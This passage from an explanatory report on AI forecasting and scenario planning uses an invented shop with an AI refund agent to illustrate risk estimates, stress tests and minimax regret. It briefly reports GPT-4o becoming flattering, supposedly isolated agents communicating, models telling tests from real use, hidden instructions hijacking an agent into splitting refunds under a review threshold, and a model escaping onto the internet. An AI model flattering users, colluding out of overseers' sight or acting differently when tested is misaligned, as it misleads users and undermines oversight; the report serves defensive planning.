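Many forecasters who seem to disagree are predicting different things. RAND's review distinguishes three dates: when an ability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so a delay that long may not apply to AI.

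Forecasts also depend on the exact question. The survey that gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, although the two sound similar. Even when the definition stays the same, different wording can shift the median by 10 to 15 years. A planner who sees a date move by ten years between two surveys should therefore compare the questions before concluding that experts have changed their minds. The Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but its question has to use conditions that someone can check, and these set a lower bar than many definitions do.

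Benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, because models reach the top scores or have seen the questions in training. A forecast about a benchmark score can come true without AI becoming much more useful. Few long-range forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines, so it is also difficult to know which forecasters to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months. In the 2022 tournament, they and the experts still disagreed about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion, so more discussion may not help much.

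Language models wrote most of RAND's review, and the researchers had to correct invented citations and overstated claims. They checked every reference, but the review is still best used as a guide to other people's forecasts.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

People who attach probabilities to scenarios argue that anyone who sets priorities already relies on probabilities, and that writing them down lets colleagues challenge them. Verbal estimates can hide disagreements. For example, Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. One reader could take that to mean a 5% chance of dramatic acceleration and another a 40% chance, and the two would prepare very differently.

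The best argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that the probabilities have to add up to 100%, and the scenarios may not cover everything that could happen. If the shop gives its four scenarios 40, 30, 20 and 10%, it has claimed that nothing else can happen. It could add a fifth entry for everything it hasn't thought of, but it has no way to estimate that entry's probability, and a high one would make the others nearly meaningless. Planners can also prepare without agreeing on the odds. RAND's review compares AI to a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be serious.

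Those who refuse to assign probabilities to whole scenarios are right, but their argument is much weaker for a single event with a deadline, because the event either happens by then or doesn't. Planners can therefore forecast the events within scenarios without assigning probabilities to the scenarios themselves.

An exact probability is often unnecessary. Suppose the invented shop has added a detector to its voice check and is deciding whether to switch to login codes, which would cost 5,000 euros a year. A large theft would cost 50,000 euros. The staff put the chance of one at 30% a year if detectors fall behind and 5% if they keep up, and assume for simplicity that the codes would prevent it. Let q be the probability that detectors fall behind. The expected loss without the codes is then 50,000 × (0.05 + 0.25q) euros a year, which exceeds 5,000 euros when q is above 0.2. A colleague who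 thinks q is 40% and one who thinks it is 70% can stop arguing, because both should want the codes. Their disagreement would be worth resolving if one of them thought q was 15%, because that estimate favours staying with the detector.

The calculation is less useful for very large and unlikely harms. If a safeguard is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is at least 1 in 1,000, planners need to know whether the true chance is that high, and no forecaster has a track record that could settle it. They have to decide mainly on how bad the disaster would be and how much it would cost to prevent.

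## Why it is hard to tell which technology will matter

The shop could compare login codes with a detector because it already knew that cloned voices were the threat. A planner usually starts with a long list of developments from a scan and has to guess which will break a requirement. That guess combines three predictions, and the evidence often bears on only one.

### Three predictions in one

A technology can break a safety requirement only if it is developed, the relevant people start using it, and it defeats that particular requirement. Suppose the invented shop's staff are worried about instructions hidden in photos. They estimate a 60% chance that someone will find a reliable way to hide them by 2029. If that happens, they estimate a 50% chance that thieves who target shops will start using it, and if thieves do, a 40% chance that it will fool the shop's agent often enough to break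 requirement B. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%, so the technique probably won't break the requirement even though someone will probably find it.

If the list has ten technologies like this one and they are independent, the chance that none of them breaks requirement B is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one does is about 72%. The shop should therefore expect the requirement to fail, even though each technology alone will probably leave it intact.

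Small errors in the estimates change these results considerably. If every estimate is 10 percentage points too high, the chance is 6% for one technology and 46% for the ten together. If every estimate is 10 points too low, the chances are 21% and 91%.

The ten technologies are also unlikely to be independent, since fast AI progress would help most of them. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each technology has a 22% chance of breaking the requirement if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. Each still has a 12% chance overall, but the chance that at least one breaks the requirement is 55%, compared with 72% if they were independent. The chance that three or more do so rises from 11% to 19%, and this would happen mostly when progress is fast and the shop's staff have the least time to respond.

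Dependence can also raise the chance that at least one technology will matter. If thieves would settle on one technique and ignore the rest, the individual chances add up, so five technologies at 12% each give a 60% chance, compared with 47% if they were independent.

Each prediction needs its own evidence. Research papers and tests of frontier models show what has arrived, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. How a technology spreads depends on prices, habits and rules. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, some fields where mistakes are dangerous still use decades-old AI methods, largely because newer ones are hard to check. Thieves don't have to prove that their tools are safe, so the shop shouldn't count on them being as slow to adopt new ones.

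The hardest thing to judge from outside is whether a technology will defeat a particular safety requirement. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A shop that uses an AI agent can learn more by attacking its own agent than by reading about attacks on other agents.

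### How well older predictions did

Herman Kahn, who had brought scenarios into planning, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) checked these predictions by having eight experts independently rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable success to "What?" for an absurdity. A prediction passed if its average rating was "Okay", the second-best mark, or higher.

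About 45% of the forecasts passed. The figure was about 80% in computers and communication, and 50% or less in every other field. The experts gave the highest marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the lowest to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. They might have meant only that most items had a good chance, but their separate list of "less likely" innovations supports Muehlhauser's reading. It is harder to say whether 45% is a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

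A later study found a much better record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists gave each prediction full, partial or no credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

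Both studies found that information technology was easier to predict. Albright's explanation was that by 1967 computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters had a trend to follow. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting AI, although well-informed forecasters have recently underestimated its progress on several tests.

The military result covers only whether the predicted technology arrived. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if a fully tested system existed in any technologically advanced country, was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment. They ignored adoption because an army may not buy a new weapon until it has to fight a war. They also dropped predictions that were too vague to judge.

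Predicting the date is much harder. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which only 14% of forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead succeeded. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened close to the predicted year, which for a 20-year forecast meant after 14 to 26 years. A planner who has to replace a safeguard in time needs a date, so the 14% is probably the more relevant figure.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology on society were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Specialists did no better in their own fields than other people. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) gives an example from Kahn and Wiener's period, when fully automated shops had become feasible but customers didn't want them. By contrast, *A brief history of the future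 of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reports that manufacturers adopted the internet in the 1990s far faster than forecasters had expected.

These success rates leave out technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster could name ten technologies, be right about nine and still not have named the one that breaks a requirement. Kott and Perconti consider this omission, which is common in this kind of research, a more serious limitation of their study than any disagreement among the assessors.

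### The Collingridge dilemma

When it is hard to predict which technologies will matter, one response is to wait until their effects are clear. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained the problem with waiting. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, when the evidence against leaded petrol became strong, engines and refineries around the world already depended on it.

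This worsens the evidence dilemma described by Bengio and colleagues, because acting becomes more disruptive the longer policymakers wait. The invented shop could easily require customers' AI assistants to identify themselves today, when hardly any assistants phone. Once thousands of customers have assistants that can't do this, the same rule would shut out many of those customers.

Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up quickly, rather than trying harder to predict. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is much easier to correct than an open-weight model, because the developer can replace it for everyone at once.

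### Britain's 2023 scenarios three years later

GO-Science's original scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. An early version appeared in October 2023 in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Since scenarios aren't predictions, a fair test is whether an official who had prepared for all five would have been ready for 2026.

| What the 2023 scenarios described | What had happened by late 2026 |
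|---|---|
| In the late 2020s, open-source developers build AI agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks | Large AI companies had built such agents, and an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had spread very quickly |
| By 2030, voice cloning is accurate and easy to use | One service cloned a voice for about $0.73 |
| As 2030 nears, evaluators suspect that an AI system recognises when they are testing it | Researchers had found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use |
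| In a disappointing 2030, AI still struggles with tasks that have many steps | Frontier models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week |

The scenarios described the important abilities well, but the abilities arrived earlier than the scenarios' dates suggested. An official who had treated 2030 as the deadline would have started too late. The agent scenario was also partly wrong about who would build the technology. It has open-source developers making the breakthrough while the big companies concentrate on computing power and data, so a policy designed around it might have focused on the wrong developers.

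The UK government paper named better planning and reasoning among the abilities that future systems would need, and reported that researchers were working on them. The experts it consulted thought progress could come from more computing power and data for existing designs, or from major advances in designs and algorithms. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, relied partly on extra inference compute. An official who correctly expected better reasoning could still have relied on a limit on training compute, which this kind of progress can get around.

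The paper also cited an estimate that by 2026 developers would need more high-quality text than existed, which could slow AI progress. Developers were already exploring other kinds of data, including AI-written text. Progress did not slow down, so even a correct prediction of a shortage would have been a poor guide to its effect.

Five very different scenarios are bound to match some of what happens. Their value depends on whether anyone acted on the parts that came true, and comparing texts can't establish that.

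### Flattery and a failure of isolation

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 that made the model too flattering and agreeable. The updated model also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results.

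None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured flattery. The company had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

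OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. Someone could have foreseen the problem without predicting a new invention, by connecting the model's known tendency to flatter with this growing use and noticing that no release test covered the two together.

This case is also a partial exception to the Collingridge dilemma. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, so it could restore the previous version in about 24 hours. Undoing a four-day-old update was much easier than replacing GPT-4o altogether after people had become attached to it.

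A more recent failure involved large numbers of AI agents. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated. Tests of single agents are weak evidence of safety if the agents can later work together. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

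The 2023 British paper listed unintended outcomes from interactions between AI systems as a type of future risk. That category is too broad to show a developer which assumption will fail. The paper noted that a new ability causes harm only if the measures for managing it also fail, and that this is hard to anticipate precisely.

### A threat known since 1994

Quantum computing is a rare case in which people knew exactly which requirement a technology would break, decades before anyone could build it. Much internet encryption has relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely slow. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer, which uses the laws of quantum physics to calculate, could recover them quickly.

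Shor's method factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, for example, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. For the numbers used in real encryption, which can have more than 600 digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it efficiently.

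No publicly known machine can yet do this for numbers of that size. The warning gave cryptographers time to develop replacements, and NIST, the American standards agency, published its first standards for them in 2024.

Some organisations may be late in replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's test adds the years the data must stay secret to the years needed to replace the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until a capable computer exists, some secrets will come out too early. For example, medical records that must stay private for 10 years, on a system that takes 8 years to replace, are at risk if the computer is built in 15 years.

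Of the three predictions, only arrival was seriously uncertain for quantum computers. Shor had proved that such a machine would defeat the encryption, and it doesn't have to spread far to matter, since a single government could use one to read other countries' messages. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's abilities before they train it. According to the UK government paper, even developers can't predict with certainty what their systems will be able to do next.

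The shop can still work out some AI-related failures in advance. For example, it can see that more than 60 large refund claims a day will overload its reviewer, whichever AI assistant becomes popular. If an assumption contains a number, the shop can calculate the value at which the assumption fails, and then only has to watch for anything that could move the number that far.

### Predictions that change the outcome

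Predictions about technology are also hard to check because people react to them. Suppose the invented shop's risk of a large voice fraud next year is 40% if it does nothing and almost zero if it drops the voice check. The manager will drop the check if a forecaster puts the risk above 20%. Any forecast given to the manager will then be wrong, because if it is above 20% the risk will fall to almost zero, and otherwise the risk will stay at 40%.

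A conditional forecast avoids this problem. The forecaster can say that the risk is 40% if the shop keeps the voice check, and this remains true whatever the manager decides. The British scenarios are also conditional. They describe a future without new government action, although GO-Science considered it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

Some predictions help to make themselves true. Chip makers planned their research around the expectation that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, and sharing this target helped them meet it. The UK government paper warned that AI companies need investors to believe in the power of their future models, which is likely to influence what they say in public. A confident forecast that attracts enough money can bring the technology closer. Likewise, a country that expects a rival to build advanced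 AI first may speed up its own work, and the rival may respond by speeding up too.

Thieves can read a detailed public warning about a weakness before the shop has fixed the weakness, so the shop should share the details of its own register only with people who need them.

### Resilience and what to aim it at

If nobody can say which technology will cause harm, it may be better to prepare to limit and recover from harm from any source. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, only one of which is alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and argue that it must become central.

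A simple calculation for the shop supports them. If each of the ten technologies has a 12% chance of causing a loss of 50,000 euros, the expected loss is 10 × 0.12 × 50,000 = 60,000 euros. A perfect defence against one technology would save 6,000 euros on average. A daily limit on the agent's total refunds might only halve each loss, but it would save 30,000 euros on average because it works whichever technology the thief uses.

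However, a perfect defence against one threat saves more than a measure that halves every loss if that threat accounts for more than half of the expected loss. Cloned voices could be such a threat to requirement A, so the shop should deal with them directly. A general limit is more useful for the many threats that the shop can't rank.

People also disagree about whether resilience can replace restrictions on AI companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* answers an opponent who expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new fields and concludes that governments may have to restrict what companies release. The essay favours resilience because it doesn't require such restrictions, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Whether resilience is enough depends largely on whether society can recover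 from the first failure. A shop can survive one large theft and then improve its defences, but waiting to learn from the first failure is unacceptable if that failure could kill millions of people.

Resilience doesn't remove the need for prediction either. Nobody can strengthen everything, so someone still has to decide which harms matter most. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience programme for American critical infrastructure, where they think organisations are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Gandhi's *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to risks from advanced AI, which could help a government decide where to start. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience as the ability to keep repeating a cycle of adaptation, so that defences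 can change as new risks appear.

The shop's daily limit would protect its money from a thief using almost any technology, but it would not stop a hijacked agent from revealing customers' addresses. To prevent that, the shop would have to restrict what the agent can read, which it will do only if someone has thought of thieves who want something other than refunds.

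## Testing requirements against the scenarios

A planner who can't predict which technology will make a safety requirement inadequate can still work out what would happen if a particular technology arrived. A stress test checks the requirement against every scenario in a set. GO-Science recommends stress tests in its 2026 guidance for British officials, along with two related exercises. Backcasting starts from a future that people want, and the shock exercise adds a sudden, unexpected event.

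### The stress test

Officials test a policy against all five of GO-Science's scenarios. In each one they ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to keep it working. Actions that help in more than one scenario are good candidates to prioritize.

The invented shop can do the same with its three requirements and its four scenarios for 2029:

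| Scenario | A: voice check | B: hidden instructions | C: human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fakes | Fails, because cloned voices get through | Holds | Weakened, because the reviewer trusts the voice check |
| Long queue | Stops thieves, but also customers' AI assistants | Holds | Fails on days with more than 60 cases |
| New tricks | Holds | Fails | Catches only refunds above 200 euros |
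| All at once | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The table shows that requirement C relies on requirement A, a dependence missing from the shop's assumption register. In Perfect fakes, the reviewer has plenty of time for each case but little reason to doubt the claimants, because they have all passed the voice check. Requirement C is also a poor backup for requirement B. In New tricks, a hijacked agent could pay 100 refunds of 199 euros, or 19,900 euros in all, and the reviewer would see none of them.

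A daily limit on the agent's total refunds would help in three of the scenarios. In Long queue, however, it would mostly delay honest customers, so a manager should be able to raise the limit on a busy day.

The two "Holds" ratings for requirement B provide very little assurance, because those scenarios assume that attacks stay familiar. Even then, a thief who keeps trying will probably succeed. People who write a requirement tend to accept a "Holds" rating too easily, so someone else should try to describe how the requirement could fail in that scenario.

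### Backcasting and shocks

In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to find the steps needed to reach it. They separate the steps the government controls from those it can only influence. GO-Science recommends backcasting because people who plan forwards from the present tend to favour quick gains.

Suppose that by 2029 the shop wants customers' AI assistants to be able to claim refunds and cloned voices to be useless to thieves. An assistant would have to prove whom it represents, so the shop would need a suitable login by the end of 2028, a supplier by the start of 2028, and customers' phone numbers in 2027. The shop controls all of these steps, but it can't make the companies behind the assistants support its login. If the staff had started from today's voice check, they would probably have compared detectors for cloned voices and never asked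 how an assistant should identify itself.

GO-Science divides shocks into three kinds. The table gives its example of each and one for the shop.

| Kind of shock | GO-Science's example | The shop's example |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that should work fails | Safety checks agreed with AI companies fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in every use | Thieves take over customers' phone numbers and receive the login codes |
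| A trend that should continue stops | Big technology companies can't catch up with a rival that has pulled ahead | The company that updates the shop's detector closes |
| Something unexpected happens | The whole world supports the same safety standards | A warehouse fire leads to 500 honest claims in one day |

The fire would break requirement C even though it has nothing to do with AI, because one reviewer would need more than eight working days to check 500 cases. Shocks can also be good news, as in the example of shared standards. A plan built for a divided world might waste money if countries agreed.

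Koessler and Schuett suggest a similar exercise for AI companies. Staff list emergencies, such as a leaked model or a model that "escapes" onto the internet, then work out what harm each could cause and write a response plan.

### How the health department adapted the scenarios

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care used the GO-Science scenarios to test its existing strategies. It assumed throughout that AI capability would be high, rather than treating it as uncertain. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the health service would have to decide how to use and govern it.

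The department therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to make the test harder. It also redefined the other uncertainties for its own field. For instance, it redefined global cooperation as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. In every scenario, staff asked the same questions about the health system, social care, patients' experience, the workforce and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and used the results to improve the scenarios.

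It is reasonable for a health service to assume AI will be highly capable, since it might otherwise prepare too late, particularly after forecasters underestimated AI for several years. But when the department dropped the two scenarios with slow progress, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, it kept only three in which AI is widely used, so none tests what happens if patients and staff refuse to use it. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of some healthcare, while many young people depend on AI companions for therapy. Both developments would matter to a health department however capable AI became.

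The department could have kept its assumption and added a scenario in which AI is highly capable but little used in hospitals. GO-Science's account of the project describes the method but does not name any policy the department changed as a result, so it is hard to judge how useful the test was.

### A workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

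*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes five scenarios that participants discussed in groups. In one, AI stalls at its current level, and in another it comes close to human abilities. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses people at all relevant mental tasks. Several rivals control superintelligent systems in one of these, a single company or country does in another, and nobody does in the third.

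The group that imagined AI progress stalling concluded that wider use of existing AI would still transform national security. The group that imagined a single superintelligence under American control considered nuclear confrontation the main risk, because a rival might attack before the gap in power grew too large. Participants added that a rival might also attack if it wrongly believed the superintelligence existed.

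Another group imagined the same system under Chinese control and identified no benefits. Some participants called this the worst thing that could happen. The group assumed that the United States would remain Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to be on America's good side. The exercise exposed an important assumption, but this suggestion did not address what to do if it proved false.

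Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the possible responses into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which would help prevent the worst outcome in a particular one. Reporting AI incidents is a no regrets policy, and being able to stop the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world is a necessary bet. Governments would normally carry out the no regrets policies and only prepare the necessary bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to carry out both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the cost of acting now is modest compared with the potential harm.

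That argument is strongest for bets that don't conflict, such as emergency plans and backup archives. Other bets do conflict. For example, the bet for a stall is to promote rapid adoption of AI by removing regulatory obstacles, while one of the bets for near-human AI is an international limit on adoption, if needed. A government that wants both has to decide which to do first, and it can't work that out from a list of responses sorted by scenario.

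### Playing the scenario out

The groups in Ottawa discussed their scenarios without playing roles. In a role-play exercise, participants make decisions for a country or company and respond to each other's decisions. This can reveal a failure that one person working through a table would miss, because a rule that looks sound may give someone a reason to get around it.

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about a race to develop advanced AI. Its designers wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks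 and university courses. At least 39 games included someone working, or training to work, in AI development or governance.

In the basic version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and may keep some of their own choices secret afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. As AI advances, it creates problems that the teams can try to reduce. Each team has its own goals, but it is also possible for every team to lose.

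An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), lists twelve recurring patterns. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Espionage was widespread. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but even when they agreed to slow down, deception was common. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it.

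These patterns are better treated as ideas to investigate than as evidence of what real governments would do. Three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper with a fourth colleague. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Some findings also follow from the rules. For example, companies moved faster than governments could respond in most games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

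The shop could run a much simpler game in an afternoon. One employee plays a thief, another plays the manager and a third decides whether each attempt works. If the manager caps each refund at 200 euros, the thief will probably start filing claims for 199.

### Choosing what to do about requirement C

Stress tests often show that each option is best in a different scenario. Suppose the shop has three options for large refunds. It can keep human approval as it is, add an automated check that sorts the claims before a person sees them, or cap the size of refunds, which limits fraud but drives away some honest customers. The staff estimate what each would cost per year, in thousands of euros, depending on how fast AI progresses:

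| Option | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human approval | 20 | 90 | 300 | 190 | 44.5 |
| Add an automated check | 60 | 80 | 120 | 40 | 66 |
| Cap refunds | 100 | 100 | 110 | 80 | 100.5 |

The regret of an option in a scenario is how much more it costs than the cheapest option there. If progress is fast, the cap is cheapest, with a cost of 110, so keeping human approval has a regret of 300 − 110 = 190. If progress is slow, the automated check has a regret of 60 − 20 = 40. Applying the minimax regret rule means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the automated check.

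Unlike the rule, the expected cost in the last column uses probabilities. It assumes an 80% chance of slow progress, 15% of steady and 5% of fast. Human approval has the lowest expected cost of the three, at 0.8 × 20 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 300 = 44.5.

The two methods give different answers because they protect against different mistakes. Keeping human approval is cheapest on average if the probabilities are right. The automated check costs 21,500 euros a year more on average, but it saves 180,000 euros if progress is fast. The check works like insurance, and a shop that would go bankrupt from a 300,000-euro bill should probably buy it even if it believes the probabilities.

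The disagreement also shows that the chance of fast progress needs a better estimate. If the chance of steady progress stays at 15%, the automated check becomes cheaper on average once the chance of fast progress exceeds about 15%. To reject the check on average cost, the shop has to be confident that the chance of fast progress is nearer 5% than 15%, and the record of AI forecasts doesn't justify that confidence.

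A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. Suppose a supplier offers an AI that replaces the reviewer completely. It would cost 200 if progress is slow, 150 if it is steady and 20 if it is fast. Its largest regret is 180, so the shop wouldn't choose it. But 20 is now the lowest cost under fast progress, which raises the largest regret of the automated check to 100 and that of the cap to 90. The cap now wins, although the costs of the cap and the check haven't changed. A planner should therefore rerun the calculation with a few options added or removed before relying on the result.

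It may be better to change the options. If the shop keeps human approval but can install the automated check within three months of noticing fast progress, its cost in the first fast year falls from 300 to about 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 120 = 165. The largest regret for human approval then drops to 55, not far above the check's 40, and it remains the cheapest option on average. This depends on the shop noticing in time, which requires good signposts and triggers.

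### Does scenario work improve judgement?

The costs in such a table are still estimates, and people tend to be too sure of their estimates. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, it typically does so only about half the time (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). In one of the paper's experiments, IT professionals were about as overconfident as students.

Scenarios might help by making people consider futures they had dismissed. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this with MBA students, who estimated figures such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range for each. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which is probably an improvement if their first ranges were too narrow. But the experiment had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because they had thought about the questions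 for longer.

A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek did have a control group, and its result was the opposite. Psychology students forecast figures such as the world's population decades ahead, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. The MBA students knew their subject better, which may partly explain the difference.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes another problem. Its author, Philip Tetlock, asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to outcomes of which only one could happen added up to well over 100%, because each scenario had made its own outcome seem more likely and the experts hadn't lowered the others to compensate. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than those committed to one big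 idea. The shop's staff would make the same mistake if they gave their three speeds of progress probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40% after a workshop. The easiest precaution is to ask for all the probabilities together and require them to add up to 100%.

Seeing one scenario can also distort how people judge another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts. Someone who estimates the shop's costs under slow and fast progress in one sitting may exaggerate the difference, so it would be safer to give each scenario to different people first.

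Meissner and Wulf (2013) report a more encouraging result. In their experiment with students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on the wording. For example, a manager might approve a check that "stops 90% of fraud" but reject the same check when told it "lets 10% through". The students also thought they had made better decisions, but that is weak evidence that they had.

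The best evidence from experienced professionals comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies, where invited experts judged real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. In the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered three times: before seeing any scenario, after working with one, and after discussing all the scenarios used in the workshop.

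By the end, 55% of the judgements had changed at the first agency and 69% at the second. Overall confidence hardly changed, and at the second agency it averaged 81% both before and after. The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% for all investments.

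At the third agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. The least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% of their choices.

These workshops had no control group either, since the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some answers would have changed within a few days anyway, and some experts may have been moving towards their colleagues' opinions. Experts who were certain at the start changed fewer of their judgements. At the second agency, they changed 37% after one scenario, compared with 71% overall. This is partly because someone who is already certain can't become more so, but the gap is still a concern for AI safety, because the person most certain that a requirement is adequate may be the one who wrote it.

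The move towards flexible options is probably the finding that applies best to AI safety. A safety team faces a similar choice when it decides between a long contract for one detector and a monthly contract that lets it switch. The experiments give much weaker evidence that scenarios make people's estimates more accurate. Phadnis and colleagues measured whether the experts' judgements changed, but it would take decades to find out whether the changes were right.

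Developers can check AI scenarios for 2030 much earlier. A developer could randomly split its safety staff into two groups, one that reviews the requirements using scenarios and one that spends the same time reviewing them without scenarios. Each group would list how it expects the requirements to fail, and after two years the developer could compare the lists with the failures that occurred.

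## Turning scenarios into risk estimates, thresholds and triggers

The invented shop's stress test showed that the voice check fails if cloned voices get through, but that failure could lead to two thefts a year or two hundred. To estimate the number, the shop needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen, with an estimate for each step. It also needs to know how early to start replacing a requirement that still works, because a replacement can take months.

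### From a scenario to a risk model

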